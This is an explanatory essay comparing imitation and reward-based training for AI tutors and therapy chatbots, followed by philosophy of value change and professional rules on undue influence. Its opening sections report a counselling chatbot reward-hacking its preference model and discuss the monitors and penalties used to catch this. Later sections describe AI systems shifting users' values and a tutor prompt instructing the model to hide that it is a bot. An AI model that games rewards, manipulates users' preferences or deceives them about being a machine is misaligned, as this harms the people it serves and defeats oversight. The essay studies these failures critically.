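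Instead of using such narrow codes, a developer could ask experts which reply they prefer overall. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, a digital health company, trained a reward model on clinical psychologists' preferences and then used it to train a counselling chatbot (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). The reward kept rising throughout training, but the chatbot's score on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39.

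The chatbot had learned habits that the reward model happened to score highly. It packed several questions into one, and before asking anything it restated at length what the client had said. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Training on experts' preferences had led to the opposite fault from that of Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart emojis and learned to ask fewer questions. Any of these habits might be fine in a single reply, which is all the reward model was given, but a client would soon tire of them in every reply. Much of the fall on the benchmark came from the communication score, while the score for clinical accuracy fell only slightly.

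Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding penalties. Every five training steps, another language model read a sample of replies, looked for bad habits that were earning high rewards, and wrote descriptions of them. A judge then checked every new reply and subtracted 0.5 from the reply's reward for each habit it found. With these penalties, the chatbot scored 3.84 on the benchmark at the end of training. It still averaged between one and two of the listed habits per reply, compared with more than four without the penalties.

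Training on longer conversations with a simulated client did not prevent the reward hacking, and neither did retraining the reward model on the habits already found. The penalties helped in both cases, but they can only remove a habit that the monitoring model flags as bad. It would probably flag a chatbot that begins every reply with "Okay", but it might miss one that warmly and fluently agrees with a client's excuse, since even Chen and colleagues' trained coders disagreed about what counts as keeping a client to a goal.

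## Is imitating expert practitioners safer than optimising outcomes?

Sword Health's chatbot learned from its reward to begin most of its replies with "Okay", a habit no psychologist at the company had taught it. A developer can instead train a model by *imitation*, without a reward. The model reads a real conversation up to the point where the expert speaks, and training makes the expert's actual words more likely. The procedure doesn't measure what happened to the student or client afterwards.

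Imitating experts could work because they already consider long-term effects. A maths teacher may withhold an answer to prepare a student for an exam months later. A model that copies her will withhold it too, and its developers don't have to wait for the exam result, predict it or reward the model for changing the student. The model still influences the student, but training gives it no incentive to find new ways of doing so. An AI tutor trained to copy teachers would encourage dependence only about as often as the teachers did, even if dependent students would rate it highly.

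Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this argument into a guarantee. He divides performance into a part the developer can score, such as exam results, and a part the developer cares about but can't score, such as whether the student still likes maths. If the unscored part of the experts' work averages no worse than −k, the same is true of a perfect imitator's work. Carey also proves that if the developer can't put any limit on how good or bad the unscored part might be, any strategy other than exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly.

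### Copying the words without the judgement

The guarantee holds only if the experts are good and the model copies them perfectly. Early versions of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, met neither condition. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads its development, described them in an interview with Depresh Mode (2025). The team first trained a model on forums where people with depression support one another. When someone told the model they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it felt depressed every day and wanted its life to be over. The team then trained a model on instructional videos for psychotherapists. This model replied "Mm-hm", and within a few turns it blamed the person's problems on their mother, although nobody had mentioned her. Only about one in ten of its replies was both personalised and acceptable.

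In a real session, "Mm-hm" may be exactly the right response if the therapist has decided to let the client go on talking, but the transcript doesn't record that decision. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of training models on teachers' messages, saying that this captures surface patterns of language but misses the reasoning behind them.

Imitation also preserves whatever the experts do badly. If therapists sometimes prolong treatment for paying clients who no longer need it, a model trained on those sessions will learn to do the same. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a model to imitate crowd workers, and it picked up their weak tutoring.

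Some replies that are honest from a person become deceptive when a machine sends them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report on a trial by Google and the British maths platform Eedi, includes the AI tutor's instructions. These told the model not to let pupils know it was a bot, and gave sample replies in a human tutor's voice, including one reminding a rude pupil that they were speaking to a real person. In the trial, a qualified teacher checked every message and pupils knew beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but that reminder would be a lie if the model worked alone.

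Recordings of experts also leave out situations that experts avoid. Dominic Candido, a psychologist for 35 years, told Valley News (2026) that he is available for emergencies but doesn't answer questions between sessions, because he thinks constant access can create dependency. A model trained on his sessions would learn how he talks to clients, but not when he declines to respond. If a client kept messaging it late at night, it would have no example to follow. An odd reply could also take the conversation further from the recordings, making the next reply less reliable.

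### Optimising a little

A developer who wants a model to do better than its teachers can start with imitation, add a reward, and charge the model for moving away from what it copied. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the usual formula. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[U(π)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where U is the reward, π₀ is the imitating policy and β is the price of departing from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the departure by adding up π(x) × ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over every possible action x. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if π ever does something that π₀ never does.

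The policy that maximises this total gives each action a probability proportional to the imitator's probability multiplied by e^(U/β). An action that experts almost never take can therefore become common if its U is high enough.

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), limits this more strictly. A quantiliser ranks the experts' actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the best-scoring tenth when q is 0.1. It can't make any action more than 1/q times as common as it was among the experts. When q is 1, quantilisation is the same as imitation, and as q approaches zero, it always picks the experts' highest-scoring action.

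Suppose that in one of every 10,000 expert sessions, the therapist makes a client feel guilty about wanting to stop treatment. Clients rate these sessions 5 points higher on a ten-point scale than the others, which all get the same rating.

| Method | Guilt-inducing sessions per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 |
| Quantiliser copying the best-scoring tenth | 10 |
| Quantiliser copying the best-scoring hundredth | 100 |
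| Reward with a penalty, β = 1 | about 150 |
| Reward with a penalty, β = 0.5 | about 6,900 |
| Reward with no penalty | 10,000 |

Halving β makes manipulation the usual behaviour, and so does doubling the rating advantage while keeping β at 1. Doubling the rating advantage would not change the quantilisers' figures.

The penalty is weak because it grows slowly. According to Kwa and colleagues, raising the probability of a rare action from p to a adds roughly a × ln(a/p) to the divergence, so going from one session in 10,000 to one in 100 adds only about 0.05. They prove that if a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the imitator. The two public reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors, and capping the reward removes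 this danger. However, manipulation still spreads in the invented example, where ratings are capped at ten.

### What quantilisation needs

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has checked each apple, whereas a strong optimiser might end up choosing only among bad ones. Under Carey's bound, if the experts' sessions do an average hidden harm of k, a quantiliser that copies the best-scoring fraction q of them does at most k/q on average. Suppose one expert session in 10,000 induces guilt and does 1,000 points of harm, while the others do none. The average harm is then 0.1 for the experts and at most 1 for a quantiliser that copies their best-scoring tenth.

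The bound applies only if the unscored part of a session can't be hugely beneficial. Good teaching may fail to meet that condition, because the most valuable thing a teacher does might not show up in the score. A quantiliser that ranked the Air Force Academy's calculus professors by exam results would have copied those whose students tended to do worse in later courses.

The limit also has to cover a whole session or course. If a tutor chooses each reply separately from the best-scoring tenth, any reply can become ten times as common. A scheme that needs four particular replies could then become 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times as common, so one that normally happens once in 10,000 courses could happen in every course. Ranking whole courses would avoid this, but the developer would need records of a great many courses.

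Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games in which the reward differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated hopper was supposed to travel forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards, so a fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation at the real goal in all three games. But only the most selective quantiliser in the hopper game was clearly better than plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that optimising less strongly would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

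### When the experts never faced the situation

Another weakness of penalties for departing from expert behaviour is that they compare the new policy with a model of the experts, not with the experts themselves. Suppose no therapist would tell a suicidal client to keep their plans secret from their family. A policy that did this would incur an infinite penalty if it were compared with the therapists. But a model trained on no similar conversations has no basis for ruling the reply out, so it gives the reply a small probability. The penalty is then finite, and a high enough reward can outweigh it.

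In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for an ideal statistical imitator. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, a policy can stay close to the imitator and still earn nearly the maximum reward, no matter how safely the people being imitated behave. More data helps very little, because new situations keep turning up. Developers of self-driving cars have run into the same problem with unusual road conditions.

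No real chatbot is an ideal imitator, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real chatbots. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a reward and a penalty of this kind, and found that it exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. For a counselling chatbot, the penalty would be least reliable in the conversations that differ most from ordinary therapy, which are likely to be common among clients in crisis.

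Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the expert would do. The exact version takes too much computation to run, so nobody has tested it. A tutoring company could try a rough version, in which the model hands puzzling conversations to a teacher.

### Expert advice in the classroom

Tutor CoPilot copies experts' reasoning instead of their messages. Researchers asked experienced teachers to think aloud about how they would respond to a pupil's mistake, then turned their reasoning into instructions for a language model. During an online maths lesson, a human tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one or ask for a different strategy.

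Wang and colleagues randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught roughly 1,000 pupils in a southern US school district over two months. Pupils whose tutor had the tool passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions, compared with 62% for other pupils. For the lowest-rated tutors, the figure rose from 56% to 65%, about the level that higher-rated tutors reached without the tool. Higher-rated tutors gained less from it. Copying experts should produce roughly this pattern, because it gives weaker practitioners methods that stronger ones already use.

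Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise. Pupils in both groups rated the sessions almost 4.8 out of 5 on average. The tool had no significant effect on end-of-year maths test results, but pupils kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who didn't, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect.

In the Google and Eedi trial, LearnLM, a Google model with additional training in teaching, drafted replies to pupils aged 13 to 15 who had just got a question wrong. Seventeen experienced teachers checked the drafts and could send, edit or replace each one. Of the 165 pupils, 91 received only written hints. For the rest, the platform randomly assigned each session to a teacher alone or to a teacher supervising LearnLM.

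The teachers approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters, often to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a teacher alone, and 56.2% after a written hint. The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and a teacher alone could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so LearnLM may have had no advantage. The trial also can't show how well LearnLM would teach alone, because a teacher could correct every message.

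The teachers' edits suggest what a model might learn from copying them. Of the edits, 44.3% changed the pace of a session, usually to spare pupils frustration. In one case, a pupil had found the right answer and LearnLM's draft asked why it was right. The teacher replaced the question with a brief explanation. The teachers may have been able to tell when more questioning would make a pupil give up, or they may have been removing discomfort that helps pupils learn. The trial did not test which kind of message taught more, but either way, a tutor trained on these edits would ask fewer questions.

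Three of the five teachers the researchers interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the model. One had previously tried to identify a pupil's misconception herself, and began asking why the pupil had chosen that answer. A model that combines the methods of many teachers can therefore improve on any one of them in some respects, even if none of its methods are new.

In both trials, a person stood between the model and the pupil. Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor* concludes that there is less evidence for tutoring as direct human involvement decreases.

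### Therabot

After the failures with forums and videos, Therabot's developers created their own training data. Experts wrote imagined conversations with patients, including the replies they wanted from Therabot, and a second expert reviewed each conversation before the model was trained on it. By 2025, more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on this work. The share of acceptable replies rose from about one in ten to nine in ten. Jacobson described the method to Crisis Now as "expert supervised fine-tuning". It partly resembles foresighted approval, because the experts had time to consider each reply instead of recording what a therapist happened to say.

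In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk for four weeks, and for another four they could still start conversations themselves. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31%, and their concerns about weight and body image by 19%. They used it for about six hours in total and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

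Those percentages compare users with their own starting point, and people who join a trial when they feel bad often improve anyway. Therabot users' symptoms fell more than those of people on the waiting list, so it probably helped. But the trial can't show that the expert dialogues were the reason, because an ordinary chatbot or six hours of anyone's attention might have helped too. Staff were ready to step in if a user was in danger or the software responded badly. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in research studies.

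Therabot also departs from expert practice by starting to work on a problem early. Jacobson says psychologists may assess a client for three to six hours before treating them, but users would not accept answering so many questions without getting something back. Candido, who is not involved in the project, thinks good therapy begins with working out who the patient is. What users would tolerate still shaped the chatbot, even though the developers included no rating in the training reward.

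A fairer test of the expert dialogues would compare Therabot with an ordinary chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made this kind of comparison for another product, randomly assigning 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, such a trial could miss a modest advantage for the specialised chatbot. It also had no group using a chatbot trained on symptom scores, which a direct comparison of imitation with outcome rewards would need.

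## Whose judgement should count when help changes the person who judges?

Comparing a chatbot that imitates therapists with one trained on symptom scores would mean asking clients how they were doing after the treatment had already changed them. A man who wanted only to stay at home may now be glad that he goes out. But Bob, whom a recommender turned into a believer in conspiracy theories, also ends up pleased with what happened to him. The man's approval could mean that the treatment helped him, or only that it taught him to approve of the change.

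Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or ways of deciding whose ratings a system should maximise. An invented numerical example shows how they differ.

### Ten weeks of treatment

Suppose a man avoids crowded places. Without help, he will keep avoiding them for the next ten weeks, each of which he rates at 1. An AI therapist could instead give him three weeks of exposure, which he rates at −2 each, followed by seven weeks of outings. His standards would change at the end of the third week, and from then on he would rate each week of outings at 3, each week of exposure at 1 in hindsight, and each week of avoidance at 0.

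His opinion of outings before treatment matters too, so the case has two versions. In the first, he sees no point in outings and rates them at 0. In the second, he misses going out and already rates them at 3. The AI can give him the full course or do nothing.

| Objective | Whose standards count | First version: treatment against nothing | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The man's in each week | 15 against 10: treat | 15 against 10: treat |
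| Final reward | The man's at the end | 24 against 10: treat | 24 against 10: treat |
| Initial reward | The man's at the start | −6 against 10: do nothing | 15 against 10: treat |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had in each week without the AI | −6 against 10: do nothing | 15 against 10: treat |
| Constrained real-time reward | The man's in each week, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
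| Myopic reward | The man's now, for this week only | −2 against 1: do nothing | −2 against 1: do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self, chosen by the developer | Depends on the self chosen | Treat |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Do nothing | Treat |

The final reward scores each plan by the standards the man would have after it. After treatment, he gives the exposure 3 points and the outings 21, for a total of 24, while without treatment he gives his ten weeks of avoidance 10. The constrained objective rules out treatment even if he wants it, because treatment would change his standards.

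Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A plan π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where θ is any cognitive state the person could reach, and EU_θ is the total that someone in that state would expect to give the whole course. Among the plans that qualify, the AI must choose one that it could not improve for one self without making it worse for another. In the first version, the untreated man rates treatment at −6 and doing nothing at 10, so treatment fails the test. In the second, he rates treatment at 15, and the treated man prefers it by 24 to 0. Both selves would rather he had the treatment, so ParetoUD selects it.

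### How each objective fails

The final reward gives an AI a stronger incentive to change people than the real-time reward does. Turning Bob into a believer took three steps to yield more reward than leaving him alone under the real-time reward, but it takes only one under the final reward, because the new believer rates the content at 100 and the original Bob would have rated being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

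Using the initial reward gives the AI nothing to gain from later changes of mind, but it can also lead the AI to discourage changes that would help the person. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what a client called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It will then encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Charlie again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his answers the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the similar objection that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

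The initial reward can also favour changing someone. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he then hates it. Maximising the initial reward means keeping him writing poetry after he has stopped wanting to be a poet.

The natural shifts reward accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, so it is little use to a man who would have stayed at home for years. The constrained objective is even more cautious, and in most of the examples the only plan it allows is to do nothing. The myopic reward rules out anything that starts unpleasantly but still permits flattery.

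A developer might base the privileged reward on the standards the man would have if he knew more and thought faster, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed for humanity as a whole. But nobody can put the man into that state and ask him, so the developer has to guess and may mistake their own opinion for his.

ParetoUD is the only one of the eight that never leaves a reachable self worse off than if the AI had not existed. It gives a veto to every self the AI could produce, including those nobody would want. Suppose the therapist in the second version could also reassure the man so thoroughly that he came to rate avoidance at 4 a week. That self would rate ten weeks of avoidance at 40 and treatment at 15, so ParetoUD would forbid the treatment, even if the therapist never intended to reassure him. ParetoUD may therefore permit less help from an AI that can change people in more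 ways. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful plan passes the test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

### The same ten weeks in a cult

The first version's numbers also fit a different story, just as Bob's numbers fitted Diana's workout. A woman lives quietly and rates each week at 1. A cult takes her to a three-week retreat, where members keep her short of sleep and away from her friends, and she rates each of these weeks at −2. Seven weeks of meetings follow, which she would once have rated at 0 but now rates at 3. Looking back, she now rates the retreat at 1 and her old life at 0.

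The totals are the same as before, so the real-time and final rewards favour recruiting her, just as they favoured treating the man. ParetoUD protects her by ruling out recruitment, but it also rules out treating the man.

If indoctrination is very bad, the woman's ratings might be too mild. If she rated the retreat at −20 a week, the total for recruiting her would fall to −39. But the convert could respond by rating each meeting above 10, which would put recruitment ahead again. Carroll and colleagues compare a similar dispute between Bob's two selves to strategic voting, and point out that it has no natural end. Adding the ratings makes sense only if a point means the same to both selves, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons are possible.

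A better objection is that cults lie, and an AI could instead aim for what people would want if they were better informed. That would protect a woman who joined because she thought the retreat was a yoga course. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution, because it does not settle what to do when someone has the facts and their values still change. The man and the woman could both read an accurate description of their ten weeks beforehand and still come out wanting different things than before.

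### Desires a person no longer has, or does not have yet

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asks whether a rational person should give equal weight to all the desires of a lifetime. From age 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer something else. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. If past desires counted equally, he would have a strong reason to write poems he no longer wanted to write, which most people would find hard to believe. But if he can ignore a desire because he no longer has it, it becomes harder to explain why he must give full weight to a desire he does not have yet.

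Parfit treats values differently from other desires. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values spontaneity and risk expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man cannot give equal weight to values he believes in and values he thinks worthless, so he has to act on the ones he holds now. If he believes he is growing wiser and can foresee a particular change of mind, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he expects the change to be a corruption, he should give more weight to what he used to believe.

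This helps separate the two versions of the treatment. The man who misses going out already agrees with his treated self about what is worth doing, but fear is stopping him. The man who sees no point in outings disagrees with his treated self, and a forecast that therapy would change his mind need not persuade him to have it. But Parfit is discussing what it is rational for people to do themselves, not whether someone else may change them. He notes that overriding a person's present desires for their own good can infringe their autonomy.

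### Choosing an unknown life

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always compare the lives open to them. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences (quoted in Friedman, 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Becoming a parent may do both. Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering to turn the reader into a vampire. Friends who have accepted may recommend it, but no human can know beforehand what being a vampire is like.

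This is a problem for a popular test that counts an intervention as good for people if it makes them better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) says in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the test works best when people had clear preferences beforehand, or when they struggle with self-control. It becomes ambiguous when the intervention creates the preferences people use to judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025) say in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may give no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. For example, if the AI leaves the man in the first version alone, he will prefer having been left alone, by 10 to −6. If it treats him, he will prefer having been treated, by 24 to 0.

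The results of many treatments are easier to imagine beforehand than life as a vampire. A man whose fear began last year, for example, remembers what going out was like. Other people's reports can also help, as critics of Paul argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. If everyone who looks into a mystery box is glad they did, it can be rational to look without knowing what is inside. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's values is not choosing authentically. Reports can also mislead when they come only from people who stayed, as with a cult, whose current members are mostly those who like it.

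Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, would combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. In a simplified version of his method, let the treated man have weight w and the untreated man 1 − w. In the first version, treatment is worth

24w − 6(1 − w) = 30w − 6

Doing nothing is worth 10, because a life without treatment contains only the untreated man. The AI should therefore treat him if w is above about 0.53. With equal weights, treatment is worth only 9. If each self is weighted by how many weeks it lasts, treating the man and recruiting the woman are each worth 15, compared with 10 for doing nothing. An AI using this weighting would also have a reason to change people early, because the new self would last longer and so get more weight.

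According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people and assumes their values can be compared. Pettigrew proposes a way to put the values on one scale, but it is still an open question whether any such method succeeds.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it will be like and who they will become. Agnes Callard replies that this doesn't explain why they should want one discovery more than another. She describes a slower process called *aspiration*, in which people work towards valuing something they cannot yet fully appreciate. For instance, someone learning about wine may taste little difference between two glasses but believe there is something worth learning to taste. Callard calls such a provisional reason *proleptic*, and thinks it can make the effort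 rational from the start.

Aspiration shows that the first version's rating of 0 could describe a man who has no wish to enjoy outings, or one who can't see their appeal either but suspects that his friends are right and would like to find out. ParetoUD rules out treatment for both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent what people think about changes to their own standards, and suggest extending it. That would help the second man, but a woman looking for a faith may aspire just as sincerely, and this does not make the cult's methods acceptable.

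### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, looks at the process of change instead. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The constrained objective prevents legitimate changes, as would a cautious chatbot that talked everyone out of emigrating or entering a monastery.

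Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, whatever the new value is. One person might learn to love jazz by going to concerts because he suspects he is missing something, and another because a cult used drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Ammann thinks the main difference is how much each person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. A recommender that fills someone's feed with jazz videos falls between these cases, since nobody forces the person to watch but the feed may weaken their ability to step back.

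On this account, the man's treatment is legitimate if he understands what the exposure is for and can refuse the next exercise. The woman's recruitment is not legitimate, because the cult deprived her of the sleep and friends she needed to think about what was happening. Their ratings don't show any of this. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when people's moral preferences change over time, a developer has to understand why before deciding whether an AI should follow those preferences.

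The ability to stop is not always decisive. A client may ask beforehand for a therapist who will not let him quit when he first feels afraid, and some medical treatments are dangerous to abandon halfway. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes, but thinks that dropping that requirement risks much worse.

Small steps can make a big change easier to reverse. In her work on big decisions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edna Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a couple who live together before they marry. A therapist can start with a visit to a quiet shop and let the client decide each week whether to go on. But a cult can also recruit in small steps, and someone who has come to love the meetings may never think of leaving, even if they are free to. The treated man is just as unlikely to want his old life back. In both cases, the freedom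 to refuse matters most in the first three weeks, while the person still has their old standards.

Ammann calls this account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education. Both are hard cases because adults start shaping a child's values long before the child can refuse.

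## How do therapy, medicine and teaching limit undue influence?

Therapists, doctors, teachers and parents have to influence people even though philosophers disagree about which changes in a person are legitimate. They all have power over people who know less than they do, or who are ill, frightened or very young. Therapy, medicine and teaching let their practitioners use this power, sometimes forcefully, but regulate how they get permission, what they must disclose, what they may gain and when they must stop.

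Judges have dealt with the same problem for even longer. In *Allcard v Skinner*, an English case from 1887, a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave large sums to its head. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal found no trickery or threats, but held that the gifts came from *undue influence*, the abuse of a position of trust to get a decision the person might not have made freely. She lost only because she waited about six years after leaving to ask for the money back.

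English law presumes undue influence when someone makes a gift that is hard to explain to a person whose guidance they depend on. The recipient then has to prove that the giver decided freely, for example after independent advice. Even if the giver is pleased with the decision, that does not settle the matter, because the courts are concerned with the conditions in which it was made.

American research ethics uses "undue influence" mainly for offers. The Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 (full text in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*), divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It defines coercion as a deliberate threat of harm, and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward or other overture. An offer that would be fine for most people can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. The commission admitted that nobody can state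 precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

Ruth Grant and Jeremy Sugarman argue in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research* (2004) that undue influence is a corruption of judgement, distinct from coercion. Their account fits the invented tutor that made its student dependent on it. The tutor said that other tutors would only confuse the student, which made the student worse at judging whether to leave, without any threat or bribe.

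### Therapy

Clients tell therapists things they may tell nobody else, often when they are doing badly, and many come to care a great deal about what the therapist thinks. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) forbids its members to exploit anyone over whom they have authority, and requires them to explain the nature and likely course of therapy as early as feasible. If the treatment is not yet established, they must also explain its risks and the alternatives, and make clear that taking part is voluntary. A therapist can therefore push a frightened client hard during exposure exercises, provided the client knew what the exercises would involve and agreed to them.

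The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, which was under revision in 2026, treats consent as ongoing. Counsellor and client draw up a plan together and keep reviewing it, and the client is free to leave. Counsellors must also avoid imposing their own values. For example, they can press a client to drink less if that is the client's goal, but they should not use sessions about insomnia to talk someone out of their religion.

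Other rules limit what therapists can gain from clients. Psychologists must not take on a second role with a client, such as employer or business partner, if it could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity or lead to exploitation. They also may not ask current clients for testimonials, because clients are vulnerable to undue influence. A company that trains a chatbot on its clients' praise also profits from the good opinion of people who may depend on it, although a session rating is not an advertisement and many therapists use rating forms.

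Therapists in both associations must end treatment when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. This rule goes against the therapist's financial interest, since a client who stays in treatment unnecessarily keeps paying.

Psychologists must wait at least two years after therapy ends before starting a sexual relationship with a former client, and counsellors must wait five, even if the client is willing. Even then, a psychologist has to show that there has been no exploitation. One reason for caution is that the therapy may have contributed to the client's willingness. The professions set a waiting period rather than trying to work out what the client would have wanted without therapy. A waiting period is easier to enforce than any of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

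Breaches are usually discovered because a client or colleague complains. The APA can expel a member, and state licensing boards can separately take away the right to practise.

### Medicine

Patients rely on doctors for knowledge and often for relief from something painful or dangerous. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, has long allowed doctors to recommend the treatment they think best, but not to pressure patients into accepting it.

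A doctor can also steer a patient by leaving something out. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant there was a 9–10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this. The obstetrician thought that serious harm was unlikely, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery and held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant.

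The obstetrician was trying to get a good result. A health chatbot trained on outcomes could likewise learn to leave out a side effect if patients who don't hear about it are more likely to take their medicine. The outcome reward would reinforce the omission, so the developer would need a separate rule about disclosure.

Patients can sue a doctor who breaks the disclosure rule, and a tribunal can suspend or strike off a doctor for serious misconduct. In research, a committee also reviews researchers' plans before they recruit anyone. The Belmont Report makes researchers responsible for ensuring that participants have understood the risks, sometimes by testing their comprehension. A chatbot could easily give such a test before starting a user on a demanding programme.

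### Teaching

School pupils usually can't leave, and the youngest can't judge much of what they hear. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, describes how people in West Germany long suspected civics teachers of slipping their own politics into lessons. In 1976, educators with opposing views met in the town of Beutelsbach and discussed what they could agree on. The person taking the minutes put a question mark after "consensus" in his title, but German civics teachers have since generally accepted its three principles:

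- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils, which means catching them off guard to instil a desirable opinion and so preventing them from forming their own judgement.
- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing the situation.

Teachers are not justified in overwhelming a pupil, even to teach an admirable opinion. Critics found the third principle too self-centred, and a later version adds other people's perspectives and responsibility for society as a whole.

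Reinhardt's advice on whether teachers should reveal their own opinions depends on the class. If pupils already disagree with one another, the teacher only needs to moderate. If they all agree, she should introduce the missing views. If they are bored, she may provoke them with a forceful opinion, real or pretended, and later explain why. A reviewer who scored the provocation alone might mistake it for indoctrination, so a reward that scores each turn separately against the Beutelsbach principles could discourage good teaching.

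People also disagree about which questions are controversial. If any dispute between politicians counted, a teacher might have to present well-established science as an open question. The philosopher Michael Hand argues that teachers should leave a question open only when people can reasonably hold opposing views. Small children raise a different difficulty, because they have to learn not to hit each other before they can weigh the reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether teaching becomes indoctrination because of the teacher's aim, the method, the content or the closed mind that results.

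No tribunal enforces the consensus, but school authorities, parents and interest groups appeal to it when they object to a lesson or a textbook. Reinhardt mentions a bitter dispute over a 2015 volume on economics from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The employers' federation complained that the book was one-sided, and the Interior Ministry temporarily stopped its distribution. A powerful group can therefore use a rule against bias to suppress material it dislikes.

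### Vague rules and weak enforcement

Many of these rules depend on words such as "reasonable" and "excessive". SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research, has noted that official guidance on undue influence does not explicitly define an excessive reward. The APA says such words leave room for professional judgement and keep its code from going out of date. It defines "reasonable" as the prevailing judgement of psychologists doing similar work, so the standard shifts if the whole profession's judgement does. For chatbots, a standard like this could mean judging each company by what its competitors do.

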